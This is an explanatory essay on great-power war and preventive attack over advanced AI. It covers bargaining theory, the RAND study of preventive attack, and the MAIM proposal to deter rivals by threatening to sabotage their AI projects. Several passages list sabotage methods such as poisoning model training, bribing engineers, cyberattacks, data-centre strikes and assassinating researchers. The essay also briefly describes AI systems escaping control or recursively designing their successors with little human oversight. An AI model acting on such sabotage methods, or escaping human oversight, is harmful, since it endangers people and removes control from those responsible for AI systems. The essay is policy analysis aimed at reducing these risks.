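# Great-power war and preventive strikes when advanced AI can be controlled

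## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Researchers in international security study whether great powers might go to war over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and in particular whether one state might attack another to stop it from getting such AI first. In a simple case, state A is a few months from an AI system that will outperform its best scientists, engineers and military planners, and its government has good reason to think the system will follow orders. State B has nuclear weapons, trails A by some months, and knows from its spies how close A is. The question is what B will do.

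Instead of attacking, B can speed up its own programme, steal A's models, offer A a deal, or wait. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection co-published by RAND, the political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that China might prefer to wait. Its leaders could let the Americans reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) first, steal the results through espionage, and expect to put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that the US government could control a system built by a private laboratory.

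Still, attack is among the options, and people who advise governments have begun to plan for it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, divides the coming competition between the United States and China into four phases. In one phase, one state is on the cusp of AGI, which is the situation State B faces. The report recommends that the US government run an exercise, in which the United States would be State B, to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

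### Why the risk survives a solution to alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Much of the worry about advanced AI is that alignment will fail and produce a system nobody can stop. State A has solved this problem, but state B still has reason to be afraid because the system obeys A. An AI that reliably follows instructions will design a vaccine or look for a way into B's missile-warning network, depending on what A's leaders want.

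Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish three dangers in an AI race: a rival may get ahead, the race may set off a war, and humans may lose control of AI. Better alignment directly addresses only the last danger. Rendall and colleagues also expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, which gives rivals a reason to fear even a well-behaved system. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call the worst of these fears "trampling", meaning that the country with the AI uses it to threaten another country's survival.

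It can be hard for outsiders to tell who controls an AI system. In the United States, companies build the leading models, and their priorities may differ from the government's, but a rival state may ignore the difference. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. It found that Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

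Controllable AI means advanced AI that reliably does what the people or state in charge of it intend. This definition leaves open who is in charge and whether their intentions are good. The residual risk is the chance of catastrophe that remains once people can control their AI systems.

### Terms

AGI is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. One such system could draft a treaty, find a fault in a guidance program and plan a supply route, without new training for each job. Definitions vary in how much they require. CNAS requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Rendall and colleagues require a system to at least equal the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, and Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, adds that it must be able to improve itself and create new applications autonomously. These differences matter when two authors seem to disagree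 about how AGI would affect the balance of power. A system that only just meets the CNAS definition might be like a very good office worker, whereas Mueller's definition includes the capacity for self-improvement that leads enthusiasts to expect explosive growth and transformed armies.

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess programs are already that much better than human players, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in science, engineering, persuasion and military planning. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, considers phrases such as "vastly exceeds human capabilities" placeholders and thinks it is more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do.

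An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. They help produce a better model, which does the same work faster, and the cycle repeats. Rendall and colleagues note that the cycle could also run through hardware, with AI improving chip design and the capacity to manufacture chips. Suppose A is three months ahead when the cycle starts. At a steady pace of progress, B stays three months behind, which is a small disadvantage. But if A's systems do five years' worth of research in those three months, B starts its own cycle five years' worth of research behind. This is why people who expect an intelligence explosion care so much about small leads. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of only months could separate roughly human-level systems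 from substantially superhuman ones. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945 fell short because the United States could not dictate Soviet policy in Eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A state that could disarm every rival's nuclear forces and prevent anyone from rebuilding them would qualify. Patell and Guest consider it far from clear that AI could ever give a state such an advantage, since the state would first have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a bearable level.

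A country has a secure second strike if its nuclear forces can still retaliate after a first attack. Missile submarines are the standard example, because an attacker could destroy every silo and airfield and still face the missiles on a submarine it had failed to find.

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack responds to a rival that seems about to strike. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no nuclear weapon and no attack was imminent. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, after Egyptian troops had massed near the border, although historians still dispute whether Egypt meant to attack. If B bombs A's data centres to keep A from finishing its AI system, B's attack is preventive. Political scientists explain such attacks with a bargaining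 model in which the declining side cannot trust the rising side to keep a deal once it is stronger.

The line between preventive and pre-emptive attacks can blur. If B's leaders came to believe that A would use the finished system immediately to disable B's nuclear forces, they would see their own attack as pre-emptive and feel much more pressure to hurry. Writers on AI also don't always distinguish the two terms. For example, Fearon uses "preemptive attacks" for what Mueller would call "preventive" ones.

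The state leading the race may also attack preventively. After building AGI, A might attack B to keep B from building it too. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one.

### Sabotage, strikes and war

Warnings about "conflict over AI" can refer to covert sabotage, a limited strike or a great-power war, which differ enormously in how much harm they would do.

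Covert sabotage is damage done by someone who stays hidden or can deny responsibility. To sabotage an AI project, an attacker might corrupt a model's training with malicious code, bribe an engineer, or cause an unexplained fire at an electrical substation. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and that security researchers discovered in 2010. It did not lead to open war at the time.

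A limited strike is an open attack on selected targets by a state that wants the fighting to stop there. It is usually a kinetic strike, one that uses physical force, such as the bombing of a data centre. The Osirak raid is again an example, since it did not start a war between Israel and Iraq. In early March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. The attacks forced the facilities offline and disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. They are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres.

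The Iranian strikes are limited evidence about State B. They took place during a war already under way, neither host country has nuclear weapons, and Iran's Fars News Agency linked the Bahrain attack to the centres' support for enemy military and intelligence work. The strikes were not an attempt to stop an AI project. They show that a state at war will treat data centres as targets, but not whether a state at peace would start hostilities by bombing one.

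Great-power war is sustained fighting between the armed forces of major powers, with the possibility of nuclear use. It could follow from a strike on an AI project, but it could also start for other reasons. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis over the island becomes a war. Mueller points out in Kreps and colleagues that either side in such a war might attack the other's AI industry to weaken or coerce it, even if AI had not caused the fighting.

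Sabotage can occur without leading to a strike, and a strike can occur without leading to war. The victim of sabotage may never identify the culprit, or may prefer to keep quiet. The victim of a strike may retaliate in kind and stop, or accept the loss because retaliating would be worse. A reader can therefore expect a good deal of sabotage, an occasional strike and no war. Burdette and Demelash's low probability is for war, so a reader can accept it and still expect hackers to attack every major AI laboratory.

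### The United States and China in late 2026

Most authors have the United States and China in mind. The leading models are American. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind; Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings* gives an estimate from Mozilla. In September 2026, Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, described Chinese laboratories catching up with less computing power, while US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. By 27 November, however, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months, citing pressures including export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. AI does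 a growing share of AI research, and Rendall and colleagues see the crucial role of coding agents as arguably the early stages of an intelligence explosion. Beijing's aims are less settled than talk of a race implies. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities but is not yet the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. It also notes that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

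### The main views and where they part

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterring bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, a policy they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates their reasoning as three claims and two conclusions. Aschenbrenner and others want the United States to win the race to advanced AI. A US congressional commission supported this view in 2024, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, which opposes racing). Opponents of racing, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), doubt that a small lead would be decisive and warn that a country expecting to lose may turn to sabotage or military attack.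 Patell and Guest argue for restraint, a policy of showing rivals that a country would not use an AI advantage to threaten their survival.

Much of the disagreement between these views is about whether the advantage would be decisive against a state with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expected it to be. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that a nuclear-armed state would remain too dangerous to invade, and could still resist coercion over its vital interests, even if only its opponent had AGI.

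Even if Fearon is right, war could still come if governments believed otherwise. Mueller holds that stability depends more on what leaders think AGI will do than on what it can do. Patell and Guest say a rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to trample others. Doubt about any of these makes an attack less tempting.

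Authors also disagree about whether an attack could work and stay limited. Advocates of MAIM think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, counters that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold for when to attack.

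The remaining dispute is over how solving alignment changes the odds of an attack. While nobody can control advanced AI, B has a reason to stop A's project whatever A intends, because the system might escape and harm everyone, including A. Solving alignment removes that reason, but it also gives B more to fear from A, because A's leaders can now rely on their system to do what they want.

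## How fear of a rival's future power can lead to war

Fear alone does not explain why B would attack A. A war would do both of them great harm, and if they can roughly foresee how it would end, they could agree to a similar outcome without fighting. Political scientists therefore ask why rivals sometimes fail to make such a deal. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave what are still the standard answers, and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) refined them. Much of the writing on preventive war over AI builds on these two articles.

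### Why both sides usually have a deal they prefer to war

Fearon imagines two players who can divide $100 if they agree on a split. If they don't agree, they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each player. Any split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

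The players can reach a settlement even if they aren't equally strong. If one had a 90 per cent chance of winning, war would be worth $70 to that player and minus $10 to the other, so both would still do better by settling on $80 and $20. A weak state may get a bad deal, but weakness alone is not a reason for war.

Unlike money, world leadership in AI might be impossible to divide, because two states cannot both have it. Fearon accepted that such a prize could cause a war in principle, but he doubted that this happens much in practice, since states can trade one issue against another or pay each other off. Powell argues that two states could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds that each would have in a war, and both would gain by avoiding the destruction of fighting. But the loser of the draw would have no reason to accept the result. Powell therefore sees the difficulty as a commitment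 problem, which would remain even if the prize were easy to divide.

### Why a coming shift in power can rule the deal out

Suppose state A is about to become much stronger than state B because of advanced AI. To keep B from attacking first, A offers it generous, permanent terms on trade and disputed territory. B would like to accept, but once A has its AI, it can demand new terms and B will be too weak to refuse. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

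Fearon stresses that a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, so B may go to war even if it does not expect A to attack it. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but it could have driven a much harder bargain if it had controlled most of the Gulf's oil. In Fearon's model, B can choose war even though the two states understand each other's motives perfectly and A has no special desire for conquest. A will simply use whatever bargaining power it has, as states normally do.

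With a little rearrangement, Fearon's condition for B to attack is:

p − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, q − c)

The whole stake, now and in every later period, is worth 1. B's chance of winning a war is p today and q after A has grown stronger. The harm war does to B is c, as a share of the stake. B puts weight d on the future, so the current period counts for 1 − d.

The left side is what B can expect from attacking now, which is its chance of winning everything minus the cost of war. The right side is the value to B of the best peace A can credibly offer. A can hand over the entire stake for the current period, which is worth 1 − d to B. From the next period on, A will concede just enough to keep B from fighting, which is q − c, or nothing if a war would by then cost B more than it could expect to win. A might promise today to concede more later, but B knows A would have no reason to keep the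 promise.

The following cases set d at 0.9, so that the future counts for nine-tenths of the total.

| Case | p | q | c | Value of attacking | Best credible peace | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift in power | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Attack |
| Small shift | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.415 | Accept |
| Large shift, very costly war | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Accept |

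When the shift is large, B attacks even though A is offering it everything for one period, because after that B can expect nothing. When B's chances will slip only from 50 to 45 per cent, it can still expect a decent share in future, and peace is slightly better than war. In the last case c is a crude stand-in for the prospect of nuclear retaliation. B's future under peace is just as bleak as in the first case, but war has become worse still. With these odds, B stops wanting to attack once war would cost it 0.4 of the stake. (Whether AI could lower that cost for one side, by disarming the other's nuclear forces, is a separate dispute.)

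A sudden shift in power is more dangerous than a gradual one of the same size. Suppose B's chances fall from 50 to 10 per cent, as in the first case, but in eight steps of five points each. At every step B can fight now, or it can accept the whole stake for one period and be slightly weaker in the next. With c at 0.1, accepting is always better, so B never gains by attacking, even though it ends up as weak as in the first case. An intelligence explosion would be dangerous because it would compress the steps into one. The length of a period depends on how quickly the two governments can renegotiate, so a year of AI progress might be very sudden for diplomats even if it is gradual for chip factories.

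Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what would be left of the stake after each side had received as much as it could secure by fighting. His version also shows that the danger depends on who makes the offers. In Fearon's model, A makes them and keeps the whole gain from avoiding war, so in the examples where war does little damage, a fall of about seven points is enough to make B attack. In Powell's model, the declining state makes the offers and keeps that gain. If it is patient, it attacks over a five-point fall only if war would destroy less than about 5 per cent of the stake, and over a forty-point fall only if war would destroy less than about 29 per cent.

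The same logic covers pre-emptive attacks. Fearon compares the states to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If a state has a 70 per cent chance of winning when it strikes first and a 30 per cent chance when it strikes second, no peaceful arrangement is safe from a surprise attack unless the two sides' combined costs of war exceed the 40-point gap. Fearon doubts that this problem has often caused a war by itself. European leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about the value of striking first. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly shrink the range of workable deals and so make other disputes harder to settle. AI could have that effect without providing a real first-strike advantage, since Rendall and colleagues expect that even unjustified worries about a disarming strike could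 make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Fearon thinks preventive motives have been more common. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon also argues that states could in theory avoid such wars, because a rising state that expects to be attacked has a reason to limit its new strength or transfer some of it to the state it is overtaking. He sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain too. A could apply the idea by sharing its AI with B, if it trusted B to have it.

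### The RAND study of preventive attack

Two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash, have applied this theory to AI most fully. They published a working paper on 2 May 2025, and RAND later issued a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They ask what would follow politically if rapid progress continued towards AGI, which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They leave aside whether AGI is technically close.

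Clark (2025) quotes the four variables from the revised version in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research. The first is the character of the expected shift in the balance of power, which corresponds to the gap between p and q in Fearon's condition and how suddenly it opens. For AGI, this depends partly on how fast the technology spreads. Clark notes that if armies and industries take many years to absorb it, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. The state won't feel this way if AI systems improve themselves and change the military balance very quickly.

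The second variable is how well different preventive strategies would work. Fearon's model overstates the attacker's gains because it assumes that the winner of a war keeps the whole stake permanently. Bombing a data centre might only delay A's project by some months, after which B would face the same problem and an angrier rival. How much an attack would achieve depends on how AGI gets built. If it requires enormous computing facilities, a few of them could be critical, and the RAND study recommends spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spares in that case.

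The third variable is how much B would lose by attacking, which depends on the strategy. B would lose much less from a cyberattack it can deny than from an open strike, and much less from an open strike than from the general war it might set off. B's leaders therefore have to consider both the first attack and how A would respond.

The last variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as armed conflict or as excessive demands backed by threats. Burdette and Demelash depart here from Fearon, who assumes that the declining state expects the rising one to press its advantage. In practice that expectation varies a great deal. Britain is also behind the United States in AI, but nobody expects it to attack the United States to stop it from pulling ahead. The same shift in power is far more dangerous between rivals who already expect the worst of each other.

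The study finds that an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Any of these beliefs about the future could be wrong.

Burdette and Demelash nevertheless judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The study's conditions under which leaders "might roll the iron dice" help explain why. Leaders would have to believe that AGI will shift the balance of power decisively and irrevocably, that the shift will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force can prevent it. They would also have to believe that they could avoid escalation to a general war, which might destroy them anyway. Leaders who accept the first two beliefs have a strong motive to attack but could easily doubt the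 other two, because a limited strike against a nuclear-armed rival that has already built the world's most powerful AI is unpromising.

That is also a reason to take seriously the study's other main finding, that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Suppose A already has AGI and a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, and expects its chances to fall to 50 per cent when B catches up. With d still at 0.9, Fearon's condition favours an attack by A until the cost of war reaches 0.8 of the stake. For B, whose chances in the earlier example were falling from 50 to 10 per cent, the limit was 0.4. The drop is 40 percentage points in both cases, but A can tolerate twice the cost because it starts from a stronger position. A's AI might also lower the cost of the war. These figures assume that AGI would give A such good odds, which is disputed where the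 opponent has nuclear weapons.

The two versions of the study reach the same conclusions but describe them differently. The working paper's abstract uses the term "preventive war" throughout its findings. The revised abstract still describes the probability of war as low, but it refers to "preventive attacks" when comparing preserving a monopoly with preventing one, and to three scenarios for "preventive military action". The new wording makes it easier to distinguish limited strikes from war.

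Burdette has since repeated the broader judgement with other colleagues. Their article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to a RAND summary, covers six ways AI could contribute to war, including preventive war, and argues that, in the words of its title, it "Probably Won't". *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, by Delaney, starts from the same theory but reaches a more worrying conclusion. It applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops it, mainly because of the commitment problem. Patell and Guest place Burdette and his colleagues at the low extreme of opinion on the risk of preventive conflict and the proponents of MAIM at the high extreme.

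The theory is compatible with both views, so it would be hard to use it to settle the disagreement between Delaney and RAND, which is mostly about what to put into the formula. If superintelligence arrives suddenly and makes q tiny, Fearon's condition points to an attack unless war would be very damaging. If AGI spreads slowly or retaliation would be devastating, the condition points to peace.

### When the two sides disagree about who is stronger

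War can also start when no shift in power is coming. If both players in the $100 game are certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 can give both of them that much.

Rival states could in principle avoid war by comparing what they know. Fearon argues that they don't because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. A state may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not use this knowledge to persuade the Russians, because they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined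 it. Russia held out for better terms than Japan would accept, and Japan attacked.

Threats can also be hard to believe. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The Germans discounted the warning because Russia would have had good reason to say the same thing even if it did not intend to fight. Similarly, if B threatens to attack A's data centres to stop A from finishing its AI system, A's leaders will have to judge whether B is bluffing.

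AI makes relative strength especially hard to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. One side might even enter a confrontation without knowing that hidden cyberattacks had already compromised its forces. Part of the problem is secrecy, since a state whose AI has found a way into a rival's command network cannot prove it without showing the rival what to repair. Nobody has much experience of fighting with such systems either, so two honest teams of analysts could disagree about the same evidence. Fearon would call only the secrecy a fully rational cause of war, because he holds that perfectly rational people with identical information reach identical estimates. Defence ministries are not perfectly rational, however, and he finds it entirely plausible that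 they also misjudge relative strength by reading the same evidence differently.

Uncertainty about the future is different, because it can also hold leaders back. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, doubts about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or near the danger is. Fearon's condition gives some idea of which effect would be stronger. Suppose B thinks that A's AI will either cut B's chances from 50 to 10 per cent or make no difference. If war costs 0.1 of the stake, B attacks if it puts the chance of the bad outcome above one in six. At a cost of 0.3, that threshold rises to about 44 per cent. Doubt therefore does more to discourage an attack when war is costly. When the cost is low, even a sceptical government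 might attack as a precaution.

Better intelligence and more openness about AI would reduce the danger in a case like 1904, but in other cases they might not. Powell's main historical example is Britain in the 1930s, which was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, the British became more confident in their judgment of his aims and more willing to fight. Powell concludes that some wars happen because a state has become less uncertain and has learned that it faces an opponent it would rather fight than accommodate. An inspection showing that A was far from a decisive system would calm B, but one showing that A was two months away might lead B to bring its plans forward.

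### What the model leaves out

Fearon deliberately treats each state as a single, rational decision-maker. He acknowledges that real leaders have biases that make them neglect the losses war brings, and that they may enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear those losses. He calls the second problem very important in practice but does not explore it. In the formula, a leader who expects to lose office if A wins the race has a lower q than the country does, and one who will spend the war in a bunker has a lower c. Either makes an attack more likely. Psychology could also make an attack less likely, if a cautious leader is unwilling to accept the certain losses of war to prevent a loss that is only probable.

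Powell gives domestic politics a larger role. He describes how factions within a country that cannot trust one another to keep to a division of power and wealth can produce an international war that a united government would have avoided. He also considers the cost of staying armed, which Fearon's model leaves out. A state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence indefinitely. B might likewise come to prefer war to a permanent AI race with a richer rival, even if it could keep up for now.

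Any such model can predict a particular war only to a limited extent. *War Is in the Error Term* accepts Fearon's conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Two crises with the same values of p, q and c could end differently because of an intercepted message or a minister's illness.

Finally, the model has only two states. Fearon notes that a government may fight a war it would otherwise avoid because a concession to one rival would encourage others to make demands. With AI, several states might be in B's position, each hoping that another will take the risk of stopping A. B would also have to consider who would lead if its attack succeeded, since delaying A could help a third country's project as easily as B's own.

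## The case for threatening to sabotage rival AI projects

In Fearon's model, state B must choose between a preventive war and a peace that will get worse for it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would give B another option, which is to warn state A that it will sabotage any AI project likely to make A dominant. A would then hold back because it would expect to lose the project. B would not need to trust A's promises about how A would use its dominance, because A would never become dominant.

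*Superintelligence Strategy* made this proposal in March 2025. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Deterrence is one of the strategy's three parts. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, describes the other two as nonproliferation, which means stopping the uncontrolled spread of advanced chips and AI capabilities, and competitiveness, which means ensuring that others don't reach superintelligence first.

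### Why a state would sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider two ways A's superintelligence could turn out. If A controls it, A may become strong enough to dictate terms to B or destroy it. They compare this gap in power to that between the Conquistadors and the Aztecs. If A loses control of it, the system threatens everyone, including B. Both outcomes threaten B's survival, so B has a reason to stop the project even if it can't tell which is more likely.

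Six months later, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same centre, defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could quickly develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. In their view, the ability to keep fielding new weapons faster than anyone else matters more than any particular weapon. They add that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

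"Superintelligence Strategy" aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously instead of assisting human researchers. The paper treats this as the most plausible route to dominance. A recursion could also plausibly lead to losing control, because the systems would be designing their own successors with little human oversight.

Finally, they think B could sabotage a rival's project. Frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury, on laboratories with lax security, and on fragile supply chains for chips. Whether attacking these would stop a project is a separate dispute.

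### The ladder of responses

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange B's possible responses from mild to severe. B begins with espionage, to learn how far A has got. If A's project looks threatening, B can covertly sabotage the training of A's models, and then launch open cyberattacks. Kinetic strikes on data centres are the last resort among attacks on AI itself. The most severe response is broader hostilities, in which B threatens things A values that have nothing to do with AI.

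Delaney gives a longer list of steps China could take in a campaign against American AI, including assassinating leading researchers and, at the most severe, detonating nuclear weapons. Delaney expects the more severe steps to be much less likely.

A ladder gives A chances to back down before the damage becomes serious, as David Abecassis points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He adds that B may not know whether the milder measures will work until it tries them. By quietly disrupting one training run, B would also show A that it is worried and willing to act.

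The safety of this escalation ladder depends on its milder options working. *Against racing to AGI* considers what would happen if better surveillance and security made AI projects very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack. B could then threaten only missile strikes. The paper predicts that this would be dangerously unstable, because B would have to choose between bombing a nuclear-armed rival and doing nothing.

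### Measures to keep the threat stable

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to work this out before a crisis. As Hendrycks and Khoja summarise the proposal, governments should tell each other how they would escalate and tie any disruption of AI to concrete national security interests. They should also hold talks to clarify which activities would provoke sabotage, and revise these red lines as the technology changes. Each side could monitor the other through inspections and other checks, such as verifying where AI chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres.

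A less intuitive measure is for states to avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If A moves its best computers into a mountain, B loses the option of a small, deniable attack and may conclude that A is preparing to take a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. In their scheme, vulnerability to sabotage gives rivals an alternative to war. Delaney notes that a government persuaded by this reasoning might build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and might forgo the highest level of cybersecurity.

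That last step would be hard to reconcile with the nonproliferation part of the strategy, which calls for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. Laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep out criminals but not Chinese or American intelligence. That level of security may be possible, since states have far greater resources than most criminals, but other intelligence services could also exploit any weakness left for one of them.

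Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threats to lead to cooperation over time. Wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt to AI development if they cannot detect and stop cheating, and the ability to sabotage a cheater's project would help enforce an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

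The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers could each destroy the other even after being attacked first, but the two kinds of threat are less alike than their names suggest.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat puts at risk | The attacker's cities and people | The rival's AI project, and other assets if the conflict escalates |
| When a state acts on it | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival finishes its project |
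| Trigger | A nuclear launch | A judgement that the project is becoming an imminent threat |
| How it deters | Retaliation makes an attack ruinous | Sabotage makes the project likely to fail |
| What must survive | Each side's retaliatory forces | Each side's ability to find and disrupt the other's project |

Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "preemption" and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But most attacks under MAIM would be preventive in the usual sense.

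Mazarr's essay objects that MAIM turns the logic of MAD upside down. Nuclear peace rested on the inability of either side to carry out a disarming first strike, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, shows how much the ability to retaliate contributes. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worth making only if the prize V is larger than

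(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the upfront cost. If we ignore I, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile when the prize exceeds the damage from retaliation. If the chance of success is one in ten, the prize must exceed nine times the damage, and at one in a hundred it must exceed ninety-nine times. A secure second strike makes π tiny, so almost no prize is big enough to justify attacking.

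The paper finds no such restraint in a race to AGI. Waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely, because the rival may build the dangerous system anyway, so even a terrible expected disaster does not persuade either side to hold back. MAIM is meant to supply the missing restraint by threatening a state that races with a loss it could avoid by waiting. The objections to MAIM are mostly about whether sabotage can provide that restraint.

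Wildeford and Delaney's 2025 article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven conditions that made MAD effective and finds that MAIM lacks or may lack all of them. Nuclear powers have a clear red line, can see an attack coming, and know who launched it. Their forces are very likely to survive a first strike and reach their targets, they rarely risk losing control of the weapons, and both sides understand the situation. But in AI, red lines are unclear, visibility is poor, attackers may be hard to identify, and governments do not yet share an understanding of the rules.

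Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM as if it were retaliation. B acts before it is attacked, so it needs to know who is building the threatening system, not who attacked it. A can expect its next project to fail too without knowing who sabotaged the last one. This answers the points about attribution and surviving a first strike but not the others, since B still has to recognise a dangerous project, disrupt it reliably and make A expect this in advance. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article conceded that limited visibility and uncertain attacks make it less stable than MAD.

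### Unclear red lines

A government that wants to deter an action has to make clear which action it means. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps so small that none seems to justify a response. If the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence, China may never see a training run that is obviously worth a confrontation.

Hendrycks gives the example of a line drawn at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. In MIRI's essay, Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. A company might already be using the same systems to write ordinary software, and switching them to AI research could take very little time. If the line were drawn earlier, at systems capable of automating research, a foreign intelligence service would have to judge from a distance whether a model had crossed it. That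 would be hard because AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. Developers also cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and they can extend its abilities after training.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that B could demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis considers this circular, because B needs inspections to know when A has crossed the line, but can get them only by credibly threatening to enforce a line it cannot yet monitor.

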